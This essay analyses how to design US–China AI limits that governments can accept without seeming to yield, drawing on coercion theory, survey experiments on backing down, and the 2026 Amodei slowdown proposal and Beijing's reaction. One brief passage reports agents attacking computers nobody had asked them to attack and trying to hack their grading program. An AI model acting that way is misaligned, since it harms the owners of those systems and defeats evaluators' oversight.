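# Designing AI limits that rival states can accept without seeming to give in

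## What it costs a government to be seen complying

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule under which states restrict part of their AI development, or open it to inspection, usually on condition that others do the same. The case for such limits rests on shared dangers, such as AI systems that their makers cannot control. Rival governments can fail to agree on a limit even when it would make each of them safer. For example, a government's own experts might think a mutual ceiling would leave the country better off, because its rival would have to stop at the same line. If the rival proposes that ceiling, the government may still reject it because its own officials and newspapers, as well as other states, would see acceptance as surrender. The design problem is to write limits that a government can accept without appearing to surrender.

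Relations between the United States and China came fairly close to this picture in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and urging Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Two days later, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Beijing had its own concerns about AI, since one of its top security officials had just published a warning about the technology in hostile hands. Later that month it agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington, which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The fit is imperfect because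 Amodei speaks for a company, and the chip restrictions he wanted would reduce China's computing power whatever anyone thought of them.

Many proposed limits restrict computing power. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers on specialised chips, and they measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute limit caps the number of operations used to train a model, or the number of chips a party may run.

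Export controls require a licence to sell or rent out advanced chips, or the tools for making them, abroad. The exporting state imposes them without asking the buyer, so it can also offer to lift them. In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Washington was restricting China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 processor. American officials use "SI", for superintelligence, as a label for AI.

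Verification means checking that a party keeps to its limit. Inspectors might visit data centres or audit chip records. Location verification is narrower and checks only that a chip is at its licensed location. It matters a good deal who does the checking. The rivals can inspect each other under the same rules, which is mutual verification, or they can use inspectors who answer to a body that neither rival controls, which is neutral verification.

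### Material cost and political cost

A government that limits its AI development or admits inspectors because another state has asked or threatened it can lose in two ways. It may have to forgo training some models, leave chips idle, or reveal secrets to inspectors. It may also lose standing at home or abroad because others see it comply.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated the loss of a position from the political damage of giving it up under pressure. One of his examples was Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held and that the United States had half committed itself to defending. He thought almost everyone in America would have been relieved in the late 1950s if the island had sunk into the sea. Yet the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, insisted that the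 country could not evacuate it under duress, and more Chinese pressure only made Washington more determined to stay. Schelling also imagined the American naval base at Guantanamo in Cuba losing its water supply. If a change in the weather had dried it up, the Americans might have left without embarrassment, but leaving because Fidel Castro had cut it off would have been submission. The United States loses the base in both cases, so they differ only in the political damage.

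Refraining from an action embarrasses a state less than reversing one, because the state can always claim that it never meant to act. When the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba in 1962 after an American blockade, nobody would have believed that it was about to remove them anyway. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that require the other side to do something, as opposed to deterrence, which only requires it to refrain from acting. By his reasoning, a compute ceiling set above anything a country has yet trained should be easier to accept than an order to shut down a data centre already running.

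Pressure can also make it harder for a government to comply. Schelling wrote that American bombing could increase North Vietnam's wish to comply while making compliance more damaging. He saw an argument for sometimes leaving demands vague, or making them in private, so that the other side could meet them without publicly backing down. Something like this may have happened in November 2026. VOA reported that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. It also reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Such an understanding avoids embarrassing either government, but it can't be verified. A compute limit that inspectors are to verify has to be exact, and making compliance easier to check also makes it more visible.

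### Audience costs and assurance

Part of the political cost is the audience cost, the approval a leader loses by backing down from a public position. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 2013, first published in 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition. Each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down loses more approval the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Fearon was interested in what rivals can learn from this, since a leader who keeps making it harder for himself to back down probably means what he says. The same mechanism makes it harder to get a limit accepted. Once a foreign ministry has publicly denounced a proposal, accepting it a month later loses the government more approval than accepting it before the denunciation would have.

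Scholars disagree about how often audience costs decide real crises. Leaders tend to avoid threats so explicit that they cannot back out of them, and the public may care more about the policy than about the leader's consistency, which researchers have also tested in survey experiments. In an autocracy, the audience can be the elites who are able to remove the leader. A government can also lose standing by yielding even if it never took a public position, because people care about national honour for its own sake. Audience costs are therefore only part of the political cost.

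A government seen complying loses reputation abroad and may face further demands. In *The Art of Coercion*, a study of pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, Pauly (2025) notes that weak states have fought doomed wars to avoid being known as appeasers, and gives Finland's 1939 war with the Soviet Union as an example.

Fear of that further demand is the assurance problem. An assurance is a promise that compliance will bring a reward, or at least will not bring punishment or new demands. (Pauly uses the term only for the promise not to punish, and treats rewards separately.) Schelling writes that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice", and there is no choice if the punishment comes either way. The promise is especially hard to believe when the demand is to retreat. Someone who moves back a mile to avoid being shot wants to know that he will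 not then have to move back a second. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, describes successful coercion as a balance between credible threats and credible assurances of restraint, and argues that coercion is less likely to succeed if either is missing.

Pauly starts from the fact that threats usually fail. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded from weaker ones only 36 per cent of the time. If the size of the threat decided the outcome, stronger states should do much better. Pauly's explanation is that targets often expect to suffer whether they comply or not. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance.

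The difficulty goes deeper than carelessness about promises. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise to stop less believable, a trade-off that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A president who rallies a legislature and a dozen allies behind sanctions has made them bite harder, and has also given all those people a say in whether they end. Pauly traces targets' fears to several sources, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI:

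- The demander may have other complaints tied to the same punishment. Washington has many quarrels with Beijing, and could keep chip controls in place over any of them.
- Someone else may punish the target anyway. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, and it could do likewise with chips.
- The concession may reveal something that provokes a new demand. Inspectors admitted to a data centre might find more computing power than anyone had suspected.

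To address these fears, Pauly suggests that the demander attach a separate punishment to each demand, show that it controls the possible spoilers, and tell the target how much it already knows.

Governments do sometimes give in. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear weapons programme by threat, 15 of which won some concession. That is a high rate for a weapon states want badly, though he includes partial and temporary concessions. The successes also include West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, which all relied on the United States for protection and so had more reason to give way than a rival would.

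### A simple acceptance rule

Schelling also named the condition that the rest of this argument turns on, almost in passing: compliance must not cost so much in prestige, reputation or self-respect that it outweighs the threat. A small sum makes the thought easier to handle. Suppose a government accepts a limit if

S + qR − M − P > 0

where S is the security it gains from mutual restraint, R is the relief on offer (the lifting of export controls, say), q is the chance that the relief arrives and lasts, M is the material cost and P is the political cost. The rule is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real government, and the units are arbitrary.

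Let S = 4, R = 5, q = 0.6, M = 4 and P = 5. The relief is then worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, the sum comes to −2, and the government refuses. Without the political cost the same offer would be worth +3. Here is how the result moves when the designers of the limit change one thing at a time:

| Offer | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original offer | 4 + 3 − 4 − 5 | −2, refuse |
| q raised to 0.9 | 4 + 4.5 − 4 − 5 | −0.5, refuse |
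| R raised to 8 | 4 + 4.8 − 4 − 5 | −0.2, refuse |
| P cut to 2 | 4 + 3 − 4 − 2 | +1, accept |

Even a perfectly certain promise (q = 1) would only raise the value of the original offer to zero. Raising q to 0.9 and relief (R) to 8 would work, giving +2.2, but the other side may not be able to offer that much relief.

Other numbers would favour other remedies. A government that cares little for appearances and distrusts the promise might have S = 1, R = 8, q = 0.3, M = 4 and P = 2, for a total of −2.6. Removing the political cost entirely would only raise the total to −0.6, while raising q to 0.9 would bring it to +2.2. The best remedy therefore depends on the sort of government involved, which governments have good reason to conceal.

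The term q covers both the worry that relief will never come and the worry that it will come but later be withdrawn. Pauly thinks the first matters more, since a government that expects immediate punishment has no reason to look further ahead. As a recent example of failed relief, he cites the United States' agreement in August 2023 to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five American detainees. Iran freed them, and the money moved to Qatar. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

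The terms also affect one another. Relief can raise P if it looks like a bribe, because the government then seems to have sold something it had called a matter of principle. If raising R from 5 to 8 in the original example also raised P from 5 to 7, the sum would be −2.2, slightly worse than before. Pauly adds that bribes don't change the target's suspicions. Threats have a similar drawback. The prospect of new export controls gives a government a reason to accept, but it also makes acceptance look more like surrender.

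### Four design features, and the cost to the other side

Four features of design might make a limit easier to accept:

- Presenting limits as mutual safety means drafting and describing them as protection for both sides against a common danger, in the hope of lowering P.
- Neutral verification would also lower P, because no government would have to open its data centres to its rival's own inspectors.
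- Phased relief lifts export controls in stages, each tied to a verified step by the other side, and its purpose is to raise q.
- A shared governance role gives the rival a post, vote, headquarters or authorship that makes it a co-author of the rules it follows, which again should lower P.

Most items on the list therefore depend on the political cost being significant. The only help for S is indirect and comes from verification of any kind, because a rival's restraint provides no security if the rival can secretly abandon it.

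The state making the demand also takes a political risk. Pauly points out that reassuring signals can look like irresolution or a tolerance for failure. Sometimes the demanding state wants the other side's submission to be visible, as Schelling believed President Kennedy did over Cuba. Kennedy was less willing to show what he gave in return. Schelling mentions a widespread suspicion that the later removal of American missiles from Turkey was part of a bargain. Former officials eventually confirmed that it was, and that Washington had insisted on secrecy.

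An American president could not easily hide an offer to China of staged relief from chip controls or a senior post in an AI body. In September 2026 Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, as The Korea Times reported. His stated worry was a material one, about losing the lead, but because he voiced it in public, he would now face a political penalty at home for agreeing to a slowdown. Concessions that made a deal easier for Beijing to accept could increase that penalty.

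## Survey experiments on leaders who back down

Political scientists can measure part of the political cost, the P in the acceptance rule, with survey experiments. Respondents read a short story in which their own government backs down, and randomly assigned groups get different versions. One group might read that the leader wanted to avoid a war, and another that the leader gave no reason. Because the groups are random, a difference in approval between them in a large sample is probably due to the wording. The experiments below mostly involve islands and trade wars, and none involves ceilings on computing power, so the results apply to AI limits only by analogy.

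### Reasons that worked in China

The experiment closest to Beijing's position dates from 2015. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, gave people in China a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader makes concessions. They then compared approval of the leader under five different accounts of the retreat with a baseline level of support for making concessions. In these accounts the leader

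- pledges to use economic sanctions instead of force,
- invokes China's identity as a peaceful country,
- cites the costs of conflict to China's development,
- accepts mediation by the United Nations, or
- backs down in the face of American military threats.

The first four raised approval above the baseline. The American threats pushed it below, especially among nationalists and hawks. This is Schelling's point about Guantanamo turning up in survey data: the retreat costs the leader more when a foreign power appears to have forced it. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion really does constrain Chinese leaders, an American strategy of imposing costs on China could tie their hands even tighter. (The "if" matters, and there is more on it below.)

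The sanctions pledge differs from the other three successful reasons because the leader still acts against the other side. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, calls this "backing up". Earlier research mostly studied leaders who made a threat and then did nothing, but real leaders often threaten force and then settle for something milder, such as sanctions. Lin-Greenberg asked whether that substitution lowers the audience cost, and the Chinese result suggests it can. A government could do the same with an AI limit by accepting the ceiling and restricting its mineral exports in the same week. That would probably help the government at home, but it would harm the other signatory, and none of the four design features offers anything similar.

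Public reaction also depends on what a government said before it backed down. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, one with an invented scenario and one that selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. This lessens the worry that any public denunciation of a proposal makes it harder to accept later. A foreign ministry can apparently complain loudly without losing much public approval, and may even gain some, as long as it never specifies what it will do or refuse.

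Weiss and Dafoe also found that two kinds of story raised approval. One presented restraint now as the way to succeed later, which would suit an AI limit fairly well. The other recalled a shared history of injustice by foreigners, which would be awkward for a mutual agreement because it revives grievances, quite possibly against the other signatory.

Public disapproval of inconsistent leaders can also help an AI limit last. In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found substantial disapproval when the government failed to carry out a threat or a commitment. Respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation. *Type II Audience Costs* (Quek, 2017) found a similar reaction to leaders who promise not to fight and then do. If these results carry over to AI limits, a government that publicly accepted one would lose approval by abandoning it, which should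 give its rival slightly more reason to trust the government to comply.

### How much a good reason is worth

*To war or not to war* (Nguyen Cao, 2025) measured the size of these effects in an online survey of 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021. In the scenario they read, China occupied part of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. The Japanese government took a tough stance and then backed down. Nguyen Cao randomly assigned the voters to six groups. A control group read no reason for the retreat, and each of the other groups read one. Everyone then rated the government on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disapprove) to +2 (strongly approve).

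| Reason given for backing down | Approval | Change in points | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | – | −0.52 |
| Japan will take China to an international court | 42% | +21 | 0.08 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | 38% | +17 | −0.07 |
| China threatens war | 36% | +15 | −0.17 |
| The UN will mediate | 35% | +14 | −0.14 |
| China threatens economic sanctions | 22% | +1 | −0.45 |

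The most effective reason doubled approval, but still fewer than half of respondents approved. Four of the five effects are statistically solid, but the order among those four is much less certain. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 318 people, which gives a margin of error of seven or eight points on the gap between any two. The court's seven-point lead over UN mediation falls within that margin, so this table does not establish that a court provides better cover for backing down than a mediator.

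An earlier experiment by Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, used the same real dispute but a milder provocation, Chinese drones over the disputed territory. Nguyen Cao puts approval in that experiment at around 45 per cent when the leader gave no reason and approximately 60 per cent with UN mediation. Mediation therefore raised approval by about 15 points in this experiment and 14 in the other, although the starting levels were some 24 points apart. Two experiments are too few to establish that the effect is constant. But the comparison suggests that a justification adds to whatever approval the retreat would have had anyway, and cannot make an outrageous retreat, such as one that loses an island, acceptable to the public.

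Kohama and colleagues also measured damage to reputation. Justifications that reduced the leader's losses at home also reduced the damage that the Japanese public thought Japan's reputation had suffered, but they generally did not change the reputational damage imposed from outside. The experiments took place in Japan, so they are weak evidence of how foreign governments would react. They do suggest that a well-chosen speech to a leader's own citizens may do little to ease the fear of further demands.

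### Threats do not always backfire

The Japanese results seem to conflict with the Chinese ones. American military threats lowered approval of a Chinese leader who backed down, but a Chinese threat of war added 15 points to approval of a Japanese government that backed down. In separate experiments reported in *Untying Hands*, Quek (2022) looked for ways one state can make it easier for its opponent to concede. A counterthreat was one of the three that reduced public disapproval of backing down, along with reassurance and an appeal to norms.

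Several explanations could reconcile these findings, and the experiments don't settle which is right. In the Chinese scenario the threat came from the United States, an outsider to the quarrel with Japan, whereas the Japanese respondents read about a threat from the state that had just taken the island. Japan also has strong anti-war sentiment, which is why Nguyen Cao expected the threat of war to excuse a retreat. Respondents may also have seen the Japanese government as sparing its people a war and the Chinese government as doing what Washington told it. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021) study the broader problem of coercion that provokes resolve instead of wearing it down. Coercion clearly has this effect sometimes, but not always.

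Economic pressure is more relevant to AI, since Washington's main lever is its control over advanced chips. The two experiments differ here too. Citing the damage that conflict would do to China's development helped the Chinese leader, but citing the threat of Chinese sanctions gained the Japanese government only one point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nguyen Cao suggests that losing territory made money seem unimportant. His other explanation is that China had once restricted its exports of rare earths (metals that Japanese manufacturers needed) and Japanese efforts eventually made the restrictions ineffective, so people who believed Japan could withstand sanctions did not accept them as an excuse.

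Chinese citizens may well feel that way about chips. If so, a leader in Beijing who justified a compute limit by citing the danger of tighter American export controls would gain little, even if the controls really hurt. Presenting the limit as protection for China's own development would be closer to the reason that worked in 2015.

### The rival's audience is listening too

In most of these scenarios, one government explains its decision and the other doesn't respond. In a real agreement, each government describes the deal to its own public, and the other country's public can hear it too. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek 2024) studied this problem during the US–China trade war. The study found that "win frames", which present a step back as a victory, made de-escalation less damaging to the Chinese government's public standing. But when the United States used the same frames, it could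 undermine Beijing's effort, even if the United States was the side backing down.

This matters for how leaders announce an AI limit. An American president who needs Senate votes will want to say that he has stopped China's AI programme, and China's leaders will want to say that they have stopped America's. Each claim helps at home but may do harm in the other country. Both leaders could at least say, without contradicting each other, that their countries have reduced a danger neither controls. This supports presenting limits as mutual safety, although Koo and Quek tested claims of victory, not claims of common danger.

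In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), Quek and Eddy Yeung found that when both sides were gaining, people wanted to gain more than their foreign trading partner. This concern weakened in a scenario where the other side was losing, because sympathy offset it. An AI limit that makes both countries safer is a mutual gain, so people who approve of it in principle may still object that the rival gained more.

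In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) varied whether a state responds to a rival's concession by giving back less than it received ("semi-reciprocity"), the same amount, or more ("super-reciprocity"). They report that the form of the response and the sequence of moves both affect whether the two publics will let their leaders de-escalate the conflict. The order of steps is also the central choice in any scheme that swaps chip licences for verified restraint.

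### From justifications to design features

Most of the reasons tested resemble one of the four design features, but in each case what respondents read differs from what an AI agreement would contain.

| Design feature | Nearest thing tested | Result | What the test left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual safety | Peaceful identity and the cost of conflict (Quek and Johnston); casualties (Nguyen Cao) | Approval rose | A promise that the rival will stop too |
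| Neutral verification | UN mediation (both of these and Kohama and colleagues); an international court (Nguyen Cao) | Approval rose | Inspectors |
| Phased relief | Reassurance by the opponent (Quek); forms of reciprocity (Quek and Yeung) | Reassurance cut the cost of backing down; form and sequence mattered | Relief tied to verified steps |
| Shared governance role | Nothing in these experiments | – | – |

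UN mediation has the broadest support, with a positive effect in three experiments across two countries. Even outside an experiment, a third party seems to be respectable in China. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) reported a survey on China's maritime disputes in which more than 61 per cent of respondents accepted UN arbitration and more than 57 per cent accepted a negotiated compromise. (Over 80 per cent also favoured more international publicity for China's position, and 41 per cent accepted sending troops in the Senkaku/Diaoyu dispute, so many of the same people must have backed both soft and hard options.)

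People who like a mediator, who only talks to the two sides, could still resent an inspector who walks into a data centre and reports on what is there. The court result is even weaker evidence for neutral verification than it looks. Nguyen Cao thinks Japanese respondents liked going to court partly because they expected Japan to win, and partly because a lawsuit publicly names China as the wrongdoer. If so, they supported it as a way of carrying on the fight. The UN also had decades to earn the Japanese public's trust, while a new AI inspectorate would start with none.

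The evidence for appeals to mutual safety is mixed. The successful justifications gave people a reason for their own country to hold back, but it is harder to persuade them that the other country is also just trying to be safe. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look to another like preparations for attack, and the other state arms in response. In *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, Quek and Bell (2025) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about considerations that should calm fear of the other country, including the fact that both sides feel it, but perceptions of threat did not ease much.

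*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Brutger, Kertzer and Quek, 2024) found in both countries that asking people to see things from the rival's side may even backfire when they feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals. These studies measured how people see the rival, whereas the others measured approval of their own leader, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the mutual safety argument has a reasonable chance of helping in the form "This protects us from a dangerous technology", but probably not in the form "They are as frightened as we are".

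The reassurance result is the relevant one for phased relief. In the acceptance rule, assurance affected only q, the government's own estimate that relief will arrive and last. Quek's experiments suggest that reassurance from the opponent also lowers P, because it makes conceding look less damaging to the public. If so, a believable schedule for lifting chip controls would both raise q and lower P. But none of his three strategies included a timetable or inspections, and people may react differently to a promise that a later government could cancel.

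None of these scenarios gave the respondent's country a shared role in governance, such as chairing the body that enforced the concession or writing half the rules. Shared authorship would probably help, since people resent orders more than rules they helped to make, but that is a guess about psychology.

### From islands to computing limits

People feel unusually strongly about territory. A compute ceiling takes away no land and puts no soldiers at risk, and most citizens would struggle to say what it restricts. Approval of a government that accepted one might therefore start well above the 21 per cent in the Japanese island scenario. If so, the public part of P would be small, and clever justifications would matter less than the experiments imply.

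However, Quek, Ni and Wang (2024), in *The Sources of National Pride*, found that Chinese people's national pride tends to come from material sources, while Americans' comes largely from ideals. A cap on a prestigious industry could therefore hurt national pride in China more than its technical character suggests.

The type of commitment also matters. Most of the experiments concern a leader who took a tough stance against a foreign state and then retreated. In *Reneging on Alliances*, Quek, Souva and Xu (2023) tested whether excuses that work for a leader who drops a public threat also work for one who breaks an alliance promise. Several failed, but pointing to the potential cost of keeping the promise helped. A government that accepts limits on its AI industry after vowing never to do so breaks a vow to its own citizens. That vow is neither a threat to a rival nor a promise to an ally,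 so the excuses that worked in these experiments may not all work for it.

People in China may overstate their approval when a survey asks about their own government. Random assignment doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose true approval is 40 per cent without a justification and 50 per cent with one, and half of those who disapprove claim to approve. The survey will show 70 and 75 per cent, so the measured effect shrinks from ten points to five, and justifications look weaker than they are. They could also look stronger than they are if a phrase such as "peaceful identity" sounds official and shows respondents which answer is safe. Respondents in 2015 were willing to rate their leader lower for yielding to American threats, so they weren't simply approving of everything.

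Finally, approval in a survey matters only to the extent that leaders have to care about it. None of these experiments sampled the elites who can remove a Chinese leader. Beijing can also change public opinion, not just respond to it. In *Managing Nationalism*, Quek and Chan (2025) tested the government's methods of persuasion in national surveys and found that they made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how people felt about the rival. The methods worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens noticed that the government was trying to persuade them. This is odd, but it would make sense if patriots take their cues from the state.

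So the government controls part of P and may have reasons to exaggerate the rest. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that Beijing has extensive means of controlling opinion, yet often tells foreigners that popular nationalism leaves it little room to compromise. Chubb's *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (2026) argues that visible public anger strengthens China's threats, while the state's visible management of that anger reassures the other side that the threats are conditional. His main case is the 2012 standoff over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, where a wave of online nationalism helped deter the Philippines from resisting China's seizure of the reef. If an American negotiator hears that the Chinese public would never accept a compute limit, the constraint may be real, or it may be one that Beijing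 could loosen if the terms were good enough.

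## The 2026 slowdown proposal Beijing rejected and the AI dialogue it accepted

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan for slowing AI development around the world, which Chinese ministries and state newspapers denounced. At a summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on an AI dialogue and on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Framing may help explain Beijing's different responses, since Amodei's plan was full of warnings about China and the talks were about shared risks. But the two American approaches also came from different people and would have required concessions of very different sizes from China, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of framing.

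### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI companies had begun using AI to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they had done so, without halting training.

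He asked American companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

Washington would have to help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the remedy as an antitrust waiver. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the government to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model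 on another's answers.

Under the proposal, China would cooperate on limits as far as possible. The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether it is building a better AI or suggesting recipes.

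Cooperation apparently would not have earned China any chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, summarised the international part of his plan as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". On that summary, Beijing could not bargain the controls away.

Amodei borrowed his title from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed in July. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, quotes the letter as asking the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter did not pair that request with denying China chips, so a Chinese reply would be a better guide to what Beijing thinks of slowing down itself. It is unclear whether Beijing replied. The letter asked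 only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so Beijing had little to accept or refuse.

### Why Amodei wanted to keep the lead

The case for denying China chips starts from what a very capable AI could do for a government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), released on 14 May while Trump was in Beijing, argues that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and even to alter the balance of power among nations. In a July letter, *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) reports, Amodei warned that the Chinese Communist Party or other governments could use the chips to gain permanent military superiority. A country could not recover from a rival's permanent lead as it could from a temporary one, so even a small chance of a permanent lead is worth large sacrifices to avoid.

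He then argued that chips are the best place to apply pressure. Under the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power, the country with more chips can usually build the stronger model. China makes few advanced chips, so he concluded that it can't overtake the United States without American ones. Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips because it takes far less computing than training from scratch, which is why he wanted to suppress it as well.

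The lead also limits how far American companies can slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) says Amodei himself acknowledges this constraint. If Chinese companies are six months behind, American companies can give up roughly six months before they lose first place. A wider lead gives them more time to spend on safety, so on this view slowing down is compatible with widening the gap. The lead also protects against cheating, since a country that can't verify its rival's restraint would much rather be ahead when it finds out whether the rival cheated. China would arguably gain too if American companies avoided a disaster, because a runaway swarm of agents would not stay within the United States.

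I think someone in Washington could reasonably accept all of this.

But Beijing can make the same argument against the United States. If lasting military superiority through AI is the danger, an American lead endangers China. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. The Korea Times quotes him as warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He cited the capabilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

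Western critics attacked other parts of the case. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. He doubts that a slightly better model would lead to military domination, since factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants for America, an important question for anyone hoping China will sign an agreement.

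The New Indian Express makes a more technical objection, using a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome of the race depends on

- the gap in capability between the players,
- the size of the winner's advantage,
- the cost of losing control of AI, and
- uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all.

Under some values in the model, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit its pause. Under others, labeled "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei assumed Subversion and tried to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Convincing evidence of accidents might change the laggard's view, but taking away its chips does not. The columnist complains that the essay has three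 paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

The American lead may also be more secure than Amodei feared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. If learning from American models is worth six months of progress to China, the gap would stay roughly the same. The article concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. Beijing would then have nothing to sign, and would avoid the political damage of complying. But the argument relies partly on China being short of chips, so this approach wouldn't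 remove Beijing's main grievance.

### What Beijing objected to

"Rejected" slightly overstates the official response. No government had made Beijing an offer, and a foreign ministry spokesman made the remark about "fearmongering" in answer to a question at a regular press conference. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also said all parties should work together on AI. Those remarks don't rule out a slowdown.

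The commerce ministry was harsher. Stan reports that it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry thus treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher interviewed by the state-run Global Times, offered a reason for doing so. He argued that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

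In its editorial, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It granted that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but said its real purpose was to curb China's AI industry and shut China out of global governance. The newspaper also argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control" (quoted in Laurie Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). So even in the fiercest of these attacks, the writers accepted that AI might escape control, and their anger was about containment.

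Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, stated the objection most directly. In Stan's account, he said Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed, but advocated restrictions to slow China down first and openly sought to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point more calmly. If Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked in ABC News, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

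The complaint about the order of events is not quite fair. Amodei wrote that his steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", so talks with China could begin at once. A more accurate objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that cooperation never brings China relief if the controls stay in place during and after the talks. In the acceptance rule, this means R is zero. Pauly's advice to attach a separate punishment to each demand doesn't help, because the controls were never a punishment for refusing to slow down. Amodei wanted them for another reason, which would still apply after any agreement to pace AI.

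Some of the hostility had other causes. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Global Times that Anthropic also had money at stake, because it competes with Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

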